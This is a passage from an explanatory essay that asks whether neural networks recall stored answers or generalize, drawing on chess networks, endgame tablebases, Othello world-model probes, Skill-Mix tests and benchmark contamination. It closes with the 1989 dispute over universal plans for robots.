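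The network was trained to predict move values rather than best moves, and a table of move values is much bigger. Recording which of the 128 bands a value falls in takes 7 bits, so the table takes 107 billion bits, about 12 times the upper limit. The weak point is the assumption that the values can't be compressed. Moves in the same position often have similar values, and when one side is winning easily, many of them will be close to 100 percent. The values would have to shrink to an average of 0.56 bits each to fit under the upper limit, and to 0.06 bits each to fit at the measured rate. Getting close to 0.06 bits would take a great deal of regularity, and a store that relied on it so heavily would no longer be storing each answer separately.

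Best moves also follow patterns. When a player has just captured a piece, for example, the best reply is often to recapture, so naming a best move takes fewer than 4.9 bits.

The counting argument is stronger for a smaller network. Ruoss and colleagues also trained one with 9 million parameters, and it still solved most of their test puzzles. It can store 0.06 bits per training position at the measured rate and 0.54 at the upper limit. Even if every bit of every parameter stored chess moves, the network could hold only about a ninth of the answers, which take 4.9 bits each.

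### Endgame tablebases

Chess programmers have built real lookup tables, called endgame tablebases, for positions with only a few pieces left. The program that generates a table works backwards from checkmates and other known results, finding the positions from which a player can reach them, until it has settled every position with the given pieces.

In 2018 Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed Syzygy, a free set of tables for all chess positions with up to seven pieces, kings included. The work took five months, with one machine running 384 threads. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that there are 423,836,835,667,331 different legal seven-piece positions and that the tables occupy 18.4 terabytes, which is about 0.35 bits per position. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need about 41 trillion parameters to store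 as much.

One set of files records whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. Another records how far off the next winning capture, pawn move or checkmate is, which helps a program finish the game. Neither set contains the best move, so a program finds it by looking up the positions its legal moves lead to.

Three equally common results would take $\log_2 3$, or 1.58, bits per position, but both sets of files together use only 0.35. They are this small partly because the tables don't store the positions. They include every arrangement of a given set of pieces, so a program can calculate where an entry is from the squares the pieces stand on. The rest of the saving comes from compression. For example, one of de Man's newer tables covers king and four knights against king and two rooks, an ending that practically never occurs. About three quarters of its positions are draws, so the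 results would need about 0.97 bits each if they came in random order, but the file of results uses 0.29.

The compression program does better because neighbouring entries tend to have the same result, and because it can store a false result where that makes the file smaller. For example, if a player can force a draw by capturing a piece, the file may list the position as a loss, so the program that reads it has to try the captures itself. The best-known lookup table in chess therefore relies on a small amount of runtime search, and its entries aren't fully independent.

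At 0.35 bits each, the chess network's 530 million training positions would take up only 0.18 billion bits, and the network could hold them five times over. This is probably the best objection to the storage calculation, but the rate doesn't easily apply to positions from human games. Endgame tables compress well because they contain every neighbour of every position, in order. Positions from human games are scattered thinly over a vastly larger space, and most of their neighbours are missing. The full set of legal positions would be far too large to store even at 0.35 bits each, since it would need more than $10^{44}$ bits.

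Chess has about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ legal positions with eight pieces, some 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial table, which Marc Bourzutschky generated and Niklas Fiekas helped put online in 2025. The table covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file, except for a few very lopsided material balances. The covered positions make up only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games, because the players start with eight such pairs of pawns and usually still have one left.

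This small share takes up 63 tebibytes, about 1.1 bits per position. The tables record the number of moves to a win, a winning capture or a winning promotion, which is more detail than the result alone.

In May 2026 Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, announced a program that can in principle generate all 2,520 eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware, and he soon made the first two. He expects the compressed set to need 1.5 to 2 petabytes, around a hundred times the size of the seven-piece tables. In the same thread, Koistinen (2026) hoped to compute the wins in about three years with 150 large hard disks. De Man thought this far too optimistic and estimated "many decades" for a single machine. Even a complete eight-piece set would cover only about one in $10^{28}$ legal chess positions.

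### A trillion-parameter language model

The largest of the 93 open models that Li tested has 1.6 trillion parameters. A language model with one trillion parameters could store about 3.6 trillion bits at the measured rate. There are roughly $10^{30}$ likely strings of 20 words. A table with one bit for each string, enough for a yes or a no, would need almost 300 million billion times as many bits as the model could store.

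With one bit per answer, though, the model could hold a table of every likely string of up to eight words. If the model somehow used all 32 bits of every parameter, the limit would rise to about nine words, since each extra word multiplies the number of likely strings by 32.

This leaves plenty of room for memorized text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia has 4.5 billion words and that English textbooks, not counting overlapping content, have fewer than 16 billion. At five bits per word, both come to about 100 billion bits, less than 3 percent of the model's capacity. Language models do store some books, and Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which commercial models reproduced much of the first *Harry Potter* novel when given only its opening words. Storing a book takes one copy of its text, while a table of replies needs a separate entry for everything a person is likely to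 type.

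## Inputs that were never in the training data

A trillion-parameter language model can store a great deal of memorized text, so its size doesn't show whether it recalled a particular answer. The novelty argument can still apply, because it requires only evidence that the test inputs were new and that the model scored too high to have been guessing, without a count of the possible inputs.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the test inputs did appear in training, and that a guess is right with probability $g$. A table that recalls every answer from training and guesses the rest has an average score of

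$$q + (1-q)\,g$$

A network that reliably beats this figure is getting some new inputs right by other means.

Addition is a simple case in which testing a network on new problems can rule out memorization. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A table of the answers takes about 74,000 bits, and a network with a million parameters could store it nearly fifty times over, so the capacity argument can't rule out a table. Suppose an experimenter trains the network on 8,000 of the problems and it gets 1,990 of the other 2,000 right. A guess would be right at most one time in a hundred, so the network can't just be retrieving answers it stored in training.

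The reverse happens if the numbers run from 0 to 999 and the experimenter trains a network of 10,000 parameters on all one million problems. No test problem can be new, so the novelty argument doesn't apply. But a table of the answers would take nearly 11 million bits, and the network can store at most 320,000, using all 32 bits of every parameter, so if it answers every problem correctly, it isn't using a table.

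The experiment with 2,000 held-back problems has a flaw. If 38 + 47 is held back, 47 + 38 is probably among the training problems. A network that had learned only that order doesn't matter in addition could recall the answers to about 80 percent of the held-back problems. That could explain a score of 1,600, but not 1,990. Tests of real networks have the same problem.

### New positions in the DeepMind chess study

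Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks on 10,000 Lichess puzzles of widely varying difficulty. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. The networks also played fast games on Lichess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is roughly a ten-to-one favorite.

| Player | Puzzles solved | Rating against bots | Rating against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
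| Network with 9 million parameters | 88.9% | 2054 | |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 94.5% | 2156 | |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 95.4% | 2299 | 2895 |
| Stockfish, as used to score the training data | 99.8% | 2713 | |

The 2895 rating comes from 174 games against people, and the 2299 rating from 228 games, nearly all against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may exploit tactical mistakes more effectively. On Lichess, the player also had a little help from Stockfish, which chose among the player's five best moves when all five seemed certain to win by both programs' evaluations.

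Ruoss and colleagues also compared the test data with the training data, because high ratings don't show that the positions were new. They took about 62,000 positions from 1,000 games played a month after the training games. Of these, 14.7 percent were in the training data, mostly positions from the first few moves. They left the repeats in because removing them would have made the test less like real chess. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

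The repeated positions are too few to explain the puzzle score. Even if the largest network solved every puzzle whose starting position it had seen, it must also have solved 95.3 percent of the others. A lookup table that recalled the repeated positions and picked at random from about 30 legal moves in the others would solve less than 5 percent of the puzzles.

The result for ordinary positions is weaker but still clear. A 9-million-parameter network trained on a tenth of the games chose Stockfish's preferred move in 63 percent of the test positions. A lookup table that got the 14.7 percent of positions repeated from training right and played random legal moves in the rest would score about 18 percent.

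A bigger collection of games would have made little difference. The first million games contained 55 million distinct positions and all ten million contained 530 million, so each extra game was still adding about 53 new ones. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a later chess-playing language model trained on board games. About 10 percent of the positions it played were in its training data, but virtually none of those between moves 20 and 50 were.

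Ruoss and colleagues doubt that memorization explains even the network's play in the openings, where it seems most likely. They removed duplicates from the training data, so the starting position appeared only a handful of times in training. A small network trained this way scored 83.3 percent on puzzles, compared with 49.9 percent when each position appeared as often as it does in real games.

When trained on only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million or more parameters had too much room for their data and began to overfit, meaning that they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. These networks had over twenty times as much storage per training example as the largest network in the main experiment, where no network overfitted.

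This supports the claim that memorization, in the sense of recalling the answer for the same position, can't explain the results. But it doesn't show that the network works like Stockfish, because a program that looked up the most similar training position and copied its answer would also produce moves for new positions.

### A missing quarter of Othello

The chess researchers measured how much of the test happened to be new. In an earlier paper, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made sure the test contained new inputs by removing part of a game from the training data. The game was Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

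Their network was a transformer with eight layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move from just the list of squares played so far, without the board or the rules. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

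Othello has four possible opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the others. Its error rate was 0.02 percent. If the test contained the usual mix of openings, and every error occurred after C5, the error rate for those games would be only 0.08 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that "pure sequence memorization cannot explain its performance".

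They were right, but the ordinary test had almost shown this already. With about six legal moves at each of the first twelve turns, there are $6^{12}$, or about 2 billion, ways to begin a game, which is a hundred times the number of training games. Most test games were therefore new by about the twelfth move, and removing C5 makes them new from the first.

The missing quarter also resembles the training data more than it seems to. The starting position is symmetrical, so reflecting the board or rotating it 180 degrees changes C5 into one of the other openings. Every missing game is therefore a reflected or rotated version of games that the training data could have included, much as 38 + 47 mirrors 47 + 38. The network probably didn't recall those versions, because 20 million games are a tiny sample of the possible games and would almost never include the right one. But any rules it had learned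 for particular parts of the board would work just as well after C5.

Li and colleagues also point out that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may include some of the boards that follow C5. They reply that the network receives only moves, not boards. To benefit from a familiar board, it would first have to work out the board from the moves, which requires more than recall.

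Li and colleagues found evidence that their Othello network works out the state of the board. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong for 1.7 percent of squares, against about 26 percent for probes on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the internal numbers until a probe classified the disc on one square differently, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play and that no training game contained. The new predictions had an average of 0.06 mistakes per board, while the original predictions would have had 2.59.

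A follow-up on the same network, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showed that the board state could also be recovered with a simpler probe. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still treats the missing-quarter test as proof that the network doesn't just recall continuations it has seen.

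Networks find it harder to predict legal moves in games of an unfamiliar kind than in new games of a familiar kind. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) describes a network trained on games between people who were trying to win and then tested on random legal games. In one example, its next move after 15 moves was legal only 88 percent of the time.

### Combinations of skills

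It is easy to find a sentence that a language model has never seen, but the sentence may ask for nothing new. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, therefore counted combinations of skills instead of strings of words. A skill could be working out what a pronoun refers to, or knowing that demonstrations sometimes turn violent. Most passages require several at once. The number of ways to choose $k$ skills from a list of $N$ is

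$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N(N-1)\cdots(N-k+1)}{k!}$$

With 10,000 skills, there are about $4 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of four. Suppose the training text has 10 trillion words, divided into 100 billion passages of 100 words, and each passage uses ten skills. Each passage then contains 210 combinations of four skills, so the whole text contains at most $2 \times 10^{13}$, or about 5 percent of all the combinations. Arora and Goyal argue that a model that can handle even 10 percent of the combinations must be able to handle some it never saw in training.

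They also give a reason to expect this from larger models. They assume that each passage draws on a random set of skills, and that a model's failures to understand passages fall in proportion to its avoidable errors in predicting words. Suppose a model fails on 2 percent of passages. If we join the passages two at a time, it fails on at most 4 percent of the joined passages, each of which can be treated as requiring pairs of skills. So any guarantee that holds for single skills at a 4 percent failure rate also holds for pairs of skills at 2 percent. Halving the failures makes the model at least as good at pairs as it was at single skills. On the scaling trend they use, that halving takes roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data.

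The assumption that skills are combined at random is doubtful. Writers use some skills together constantly and others almost never, so the training text may cover most of the combinations people need, even if it covers few of the possible ones.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by choosing combinations of skills and topics at random. It uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. Each test picks $k$ skills and one topic, and the model has to show all the skills in a text on that topic of at most $k-1$ sentences. There are about 7.9 billion possible tests with five skills and 127 billion with six.

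In one test, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had to write a text about duelling that included a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. It wrote a boast by a duellist who was as sure of victory as of an object falling to the ground, and who said that only uneven terrain could defeat him. The first version had four sentences, which GPT-4 cut to three when asked to check its answer.

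GPT-4 also graded the texts. The table gives the percentage of combinations for which a model earned full marks in at least one of three attempts. In the strict version, Yu and colleagues left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | |
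| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

When LLaMA-2 graded the ordinary version, GPT-4 earned full marks for 63 percent of the five-skill combinations and 27 percent of the six-skill ones. Lenient self-grading therefore doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's success.

The number of combinations doesn't prove that any of them were new, because a training set can contain more sentences than there are five-skill tests. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often a given combination would turn up by chance. If a skill appears in a share $p_s$ of short texts and a topic in a share $p_t$, a collection of $L$ texts should contain about

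$$p_s^k \, p_t \, L$$

examples of each combination. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so they used a public collection called RedPajama. They put $p_s$ at no more than 0.0144, $p_t$ at 0.0022 and $L$ at 50 billion. This gives at most 0.07 examples per combination for five skills and 0.001 for six, so the collection could cover no more than 7 percent and 0.1 percent of the combinations. GPT-4 managed 12 and 8 percent in the strict version. Yu and colleagues concluded that at least a third of its successes were combinations it had never seen.

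The evidence from five skills is fragile. The formula assumes that skills occur independently, an assumption Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If five skills occur together twice as often as the formula predicts, or if GPT-4's training data was twice the size of RedPajama, recall could account for the whole score. The sample is also small. Only about 39 of the 100 five-skill combinations would contain none of the 17 common skills, so the 12 percent probably represents about five successes, and recall alone could have produced two or three of those.

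The results with six skills are much better evidence, even though the 8 percent success rate probably represents only two or three successes. Recall should have produced almost none, and that would change only if the estimate were wrong by a factor of about 80.

Later work shows that much smaller models can improve at this with training. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the model on other kinds of skills, such as logic and physical common sense. Its success rate at combining three of these skills rose from 4 to 37 percent, and at combining four from 1 to 9 percent. Training only on single-skill texts left the three-skill score at 5 percent, so the training texts had to combine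 skills, but they didn't have to include the particular combinations in the test.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The test also has a limit that better models won't remove, because a new combination of skills may not require much interaction between them. For example, a writer can put a metaphor in one sentence and a red herring in the next, using a familiar pattern for each.

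### New wording and new content

Researchers can also check how much of a model's writing is absent from its training data. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for models whose training data is public, using story endings, lines of poetry and solutions to practical problems. Depending on the task, 57 to 75 percent of the six-token sequences that OLMo-7B produced were not in its training data (a token is a word or part of one). For texts written by people, the range was 46 to 80 percent.

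By this measure, the model recited very little. But a model can produce more new sequences just by choosing its words more randomly. When Padmakumar and colleagues tried this with OLMo-7B, the share of new sequences kept rising while the quality eventually fell. They therefore combined newness and quality in one score, and the basic models scored worse than people.

A paraphrase of training text also counts as new if we compare only the words. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, instead searched the full training data of the SmolLM models for the passages closest in meaning to each generated text. Any text on a common subject resembles something in such a large collection, so they ran the same search on human texts from outside the training data as a baseline.

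SmolLM's continuations of human texts were about as close to the training data as new human writing is. Texts it wrote without a prompt were closer, especially the short ones. Davydov and colleagues found that the models reused training material over much longer stretches than word-by-word comparisons had suggested. A paragraph can therefore consist mostly of new word sequences even when the training data contains a paragraph with the same content.

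### Answering from near matches

The same problem affects tests of what models can do. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for "semantic duplicates", their term for training items that look different from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. For example, a test of basic Python programming asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains one that does the same job with different names and a different method.

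They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in that Python test, and for 76 percent of the problems in a harder set from programming contests. They had searched only 1 percent of the general training text, along with all the data from later stages of training. The best of the filters that companies use to remove test questions caught only 6.5 percent of the duplicates. One of the training sets also contained almost half of a logic-puzzle test word for word. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

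To test whether near matches help, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which had no reworded versions in the added data. Its accuracy didn't rise on a related test, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. Training on texts that were merely similar to the test problems made almost no difference. A model can thus do well on problems it has never seen because it was trained on others of the same type, but the skill may not extend much further.

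The share of repeated chess positions also leaves out near matches. The 77-character description the DeepMind network receives includes the move number and a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. If Ruoss and colleagues compared whole descriptions, a position that differed from a training position only in these two numbers would count as new.

Larger differences may not matter either. In the earlier example of checkmate on d8, a program could safely copy the move to the board with the pawn on h3, but copying it to the board with the knight on b7 would lose the rook. Both boards differ from the original by one piece, so counting misplaced pieces doesn't show which difference matters. To copy answers safely, the program needs a measure of similarity that accounts for which pieces guard d8, and such a measure already contains some knowledge of chess.

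Puzzles are a fairly hard test for crude copying, because their solutions often depend on exactly where one piece stands. Researchers could test this directly by giving a copying program the same training positions and counting how many of the same puzzles it solves. Its score would be a fairer baseline for the network than the 5 percent from recall and random moves.

Storage also limits how much a network could copy. The compact table of answers can't find near matches, because its hash function sends similar positions to unrelated slots, so the network would have to store the positions themselves. A legal chess position takes about 148 bits if all are equally likely. At the measured rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest network could hold about 6 million positions with their best moves, roughly 1 percent of its training positions. The smallest could hold about 200,000, yet it solved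 88.9 percent of the puzzles. These figures are probably too low, since positions from human games would compress further, but the network would still have to leave out many of its training positions.

A network could save far more space by storing only the parts of a position that affect the answer, but each stored item would then be a heuristic.

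## Arbitrary and structured functions: the 1989 dispute over universal plans

Robotics researchers debated an argument closely related to the capacity argument. They disagreed about whether a machine could have an answer ready for every situation or would have to work some out on the spot. The main exchange consists of four articles in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989).

Most planning programs at the time worked out a whole sequence of actions before the robot took the first one. If a baby then wandered in and knocked over the blocks the robot was stacking, the program had to plan again. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Marcel Schoppers (1989) developed an alternative, which he called a universal plan, that makes no assumptions about what will happen next. It fixes an action in advance for every possible situation, including a fallen tower,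 so the robot only has to read its sensors and take the corresponding action. In the terms used earlier for chess, a universal plan is a policy.

Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that a universal plan would be far too big. He was willing to ignore the time it took to prepare one.

### Counting plans and circuits

Ginsberg assumed that engineers would build the plan as a circuit of gates. A gate takes two yes-or-no signals and returns one. Its inputs have four possible combinations and it can return yes or no for each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ types of gate. The circuit receives signals from $n$ yes-or-no sensors and controls $a$ actuators, each triggering one action. He also assumed that every combination of sensor readings can occur, and that the readings determine what the robot should do.

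With $n$ sensors there are $2^n$ situations. In each one the actuators can be on or off in $2^a$ combinations, so the number of universal plans is

$$(2^a)^{2^n}$$

Two sensors and one actuator allow 16 plans, and a single gate of the right type can carry out any of them. Five sensors allow over four billion plans, and 20 sensors allow $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

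The number of circuits grows much more slowly. To specify a circuit of $g$ gates, a designer picks one of 16 types for each gate and then chooses where each of the $2g$ gate inputs and $a$ actuators gets its signal. The source can be any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. That gives at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

circuits. If every plan is to have a circuit, this number must be at least as large as the number of plans. For 20 sensors and one actuator, taking logarithms turns the condition into

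$$4g + (2g+1)\log_2(g+20) \ge 1{,}048{,}576$$

which requires about 31,000 gates. Nearly all plans need about that many, not just a few awkward ones. Circuits of 30,000 gates can carry out fewer than one plan in $2^{36{,}000}$.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates for a typical plan with one actuator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 15 billion |

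Ginsberg described the growth as "on the order of" $2^n$. His formula gives a value closer to $2^n$ divided by a small multiple of $n$, which is still exponential.

Claude Shannon had proved much the same thing for circuits made of switches forty years earlier, in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). He showed that nearly all functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs need a circuit whose size grows roughly as $2^n/n$, which is about 52,000 for 20 inputs. The 31,000 figure is lower because its formula counts the same circuit again for each different ordering of its gates. Removing these duplicates raises the figure to about 50,000.

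This is the storage limit for networks in another form. Each of the 31,000 gates takes about 34 bits to specify, so the whole circuit takes about a million bits, or one for each situation. A circuit for a typical plan therefore needs about as many bits as a table of answers.

A robot could perhaps manage with an approximate plan. Ginsberg replied that even a plan that specifies only whether to act, and not how, needs exponentially many gates. But such a plan still has to be right in every situation. *Information Theory and the Complexity of Switching Networks* (1975) raises the more useful question of how much smaller a circuit can be if it is allowed some wrong answers.

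Counting gives a rough estimate of the gates needed if the circuit may be wrong in a tenth of the situations. Listing its errors would take about 0.47 bits per situation, the same as recording flips of a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten. The circuit then needs to encode only the other 0.53 bits. This lowers the requirement from 31,000 gates to about 17,000, a modest reduction for so many errors.

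Leaving out situations that never arise lowers the requirement far more. If only 5,000 of the million sensor combinations ever come up, then by the same formula a typical plan covering them needs about 250 gates. Ginsberg wrote that he would not try to argue against planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones".

### Why the same proof would rule out vision

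David Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the proof is about arbitrary functions, not sensors or robots, and would apply equally well to any other computation. A camera with 1,000 black-or-white pixels can produce $2^{1000}$ images, so by the same count a typical yes-or-no judgement about them would need around $10^{298}$ gates, which would make vision impossible. Chapman added that business data processing would be impossible too, since the work would grow exponentially with the number of records.

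Vision is possible because the judgements that people and machines make about images are structured, whereas a typical function is arbitrary. In an arbitrary function, each answer is independent of the others, as if someone had tossed a coin for every input, so the shortest description of the function is its full table. A structured function has a much shorter description. Abu-Mostafa (1986) made this difference measurable by scoring a function's randomness by the length of its shortest description, and separately scored the resources needed to build a device that computes it.

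A plan's table can be much larger than the circuit that computes it. For example, a plan with 20 sensors might act whenever an odd number of them are on. Its table has over a million entries, but 19 gates can compute it. Each gate turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and passes the result along.

Chapman pointed to two sources of structure in the world. Many combinations of inputs can't occur, which contradicts the assumption that the sensors are independent. A machine can also sort the remaining inputs into categories with fairly little computation and treat all the inputs in a category alike.

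Ginsberg had already allowed that a particular plan might need far fewer gates than a typical one, but he thought anyone relying on this had to give a reason to expect it, and he doubted there was one. He argued that in chess, the right move in one position is likely to be very different from the right move after a single piece is shifted by one square, so there is no reason to expect a compact plan. The plan with 20 sensors is a counterexample to that inference, because changing any one sensor reverses its answer, yet it needs only 19 gates.

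In Ginsberg's other, stronger example, someone is trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a few attempts, the person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice depends on things like whose baby it is. Ginsberg took this to show that even a simple task depends subtly on a great many sensors. He may well be right, but a decision that depends on many things can still follow from a manageable number of rules.

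The DeepMind chess network is also evidence against Ginsberg's pessimism about chess, since it plays well without a separate planner. Ginsberg considered a complete and exact plan hopeless, and the network isn't one. But he also thought that approximate plans suited only activities that take little thought, such as walking, and grandmaster-level chess isn't one of them, even in fast games.

### Stacking 45 blocks with 152 gates

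Ginsberg had proposed a test case of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than $9! = 362{,}880$ arrangements, and a universal plan needs an action for each. The roboticist Nils Nilsson had written a plan for the task, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg found it "hardly surprising" that a plan with such sensors could be small.

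Chapman answered with a program called Blockhead, which he wrote in a day. It copies any stack of lettered blocks. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have $45!$ or about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. Its decision-making circuit has 152 gates.

A separate visual system gives the circuit information about parts of the scene, never a description of the whole. The visual system keeps five markers, each pointing to one place in the image, and for each marker it reports whether there is a block, the table or empty space there. It also reports the letter on a marked block and whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit can move a marker a set distance, send it to the next object in some direction, place it on top of another marker, or have the visual system find an object, such as a block with the letter "e". The circuit's only physical action is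 to put one marked object on another.

Blockhead treats the rightmost stack as the one to copy, and starts from the bottom.

1. It places a marker on any block and moves it down until it reaches the table, then up again onto the lowest block. It then sends the marker to the right from block to block until there are no more. The marker is now on the bottom block of the model, which has the letter "e".
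2. It has the visual system find a block with that letter and marks it.
3. It moves another marker up from this block until it reaches empty space, then back down one, which gives the top of whatever is piled on the block. If the top is not the block itself, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and repeats the step.
4. It puts the wanted block in place, on the table the first time and on the growing copy after that.
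5. It moves the first marker up one block in the model. If it finds empty space there, the copy is complete. Otherwise it reads the new letter and goes back to step 2.

This procedure does not depend on which blocks are in the way, because it puts them all on the table. Chapman blamed the problem's apparent difficulty on its usual representation as a database of facts, such as which block is on which. A program that starts from such a database has to distinguish a huge number of arrangements that all require the same action.

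The count of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which does much of the computation. To find a block with the letter "e", the visual system has to examine the whole scene. Chapman acknowledged that Blockhead's visual system reads the positions and letters directly from the program's own data rather than from an image, and that it ignores such problems as separating objects from their background and coping with noise.

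This only partly resembles the weakness that Ginsberg found in Nilsson's plan. Nilsson's sensors reported the next step of the solution, whereas Blockhead's visual system reports only what is at a marked place, and the same operations would serve for many other tasks. Finding a letter among 45 blocks takes at most 45 comparisons, so the work grows in proportion to the number of blocks, not the number of arrangements. Reading letters from a real image would take much more computation, but that amount doesn't grow with the number of arrangements either.

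Blockhead also stores the locations of its markers, so it can respond differently to the same scene at different times, whereas a universal plan always responds the same way to the same sensor readings. Chapman considered this stored state a second reason why the count doesn't apply. He cited John Tsotsos, who found that vision with no state and no restriction on the possible images would take exponentially large circuits, while a small amount of state reduces the required size to linear.

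In Blockhead, though, most of the saving probably comes from the structure of the task, and little of it from the state. An engineer could remove the state by building a chain of copies of the circuit, each of which passes its marker positions to the next. If choosing a block to move takes 500 marker steps, the chain needs 76,000 gates and 500 copies of the visual system. It would also have to work out from the scene which stack is the unfinished copy. The chain would be much bigger than the original circuit, but still tiny compared with a table of $10^{56}$ entries.

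A forward pass through a chess network works like the chain and keeps nothing for the next position.

### Plans as caches

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) described the issue as a trade-off between time and space. A cache stores results so that a machine doesn't have to compute them again. A universal plan caches reactions to whole classes of situations, which takes up memory but reduces a robot's average response time. Schoppers thought Ginsberg was arguing from one extreme, computing everything as needed, against the other, storing everything. He considered both extremes undesirable but defended using more space.

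Schoppers's thesis explains how the store grows. Before any planning, the robot has a set of rules describing what its actions do. In most situations it can search these for something to do next, though the result might be "both too late and seriously wrong". A planner then solves problems ahead of time and adds rules that help the robot avoid pitfalls, which Schoppers compared to advice. The resulting store is much closer to a compressed table of heuristics than to a verbatim lookup table.

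Ginsberg noted that Schoppers's way of organizing the store made finding the right entry only about 30 percent faster, and he suspected that most of the effort goes into deciding what to do when there is no entry.

Schoppers addressed the argument about size later, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994). He rejected what he called the "Shannon/Ginsberg" estimate because it treats the inputs as independent. He based his own estimate on the number of situations that can occur, $w$, and found that the average plan's size grows in proportion to $w/\log w$. That alone doesn't help much, because $N$ blocks can be in roughly $N^N$ situations. For nine blocks, $w$ is about 387 million and $w/\log_2 w$ is about 14 million.

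Real universal plans for stacking blocks grow only in proportion to $N^3$, which is 729 for nine blocks. Schoppers traced the difference to variables, which let one rule apply to many objects. For example, the rule "if $y$ is on $x$ and you need $x$ clear, move $y$ to the table" covers every pair of blocks. Without variables, a plan for nine blocks would need 72 versions of this rule.

He also derived a general formula for the expected size of a plan with variables,

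$$\left(\frac{w}{\log w}\right)^{1/\log_p\left(p+(b-1)v\right)}$$

up to a constant factor. Here $p$ is the number of conditions that must hold before an action, $v$ is the number of those conditions that introduce a new variable, and $b$ is the number of objects each variable can stand for. If no condition introduces a variable, the exponent is 1 and nothing changes. With three conditions, one new variable and nine objects, the exponent is 0.46, and 14 million shrinks to about 1,900.

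*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) begins with a distinction that Ginsberg thought he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted. Pure reactive plans specify an action in every situation, while caching reactive plans do so only in some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. His objection to a complete plan does not rule out a cache, provided that the robot can still plan when the cache contains no action for its situation.

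The DeepMind network fits neither description neatly. It resembles a cache because it learned from the results of Stockfish's searches, but it returns a score for every position it receives.

### Planners face the same limit

Ginsberg noticed that his proof also applied to planning, the approach he defended, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He still believed that planning was possible, because people solve problems by "figuring out what to do" and a machine might too. He admitted that this depends on the world being predictable, and that his argument would fail if there were "no rhyme or reason to things". Chapman quoted this admission against him, because a predictable world also makes a small set of reactions possible.

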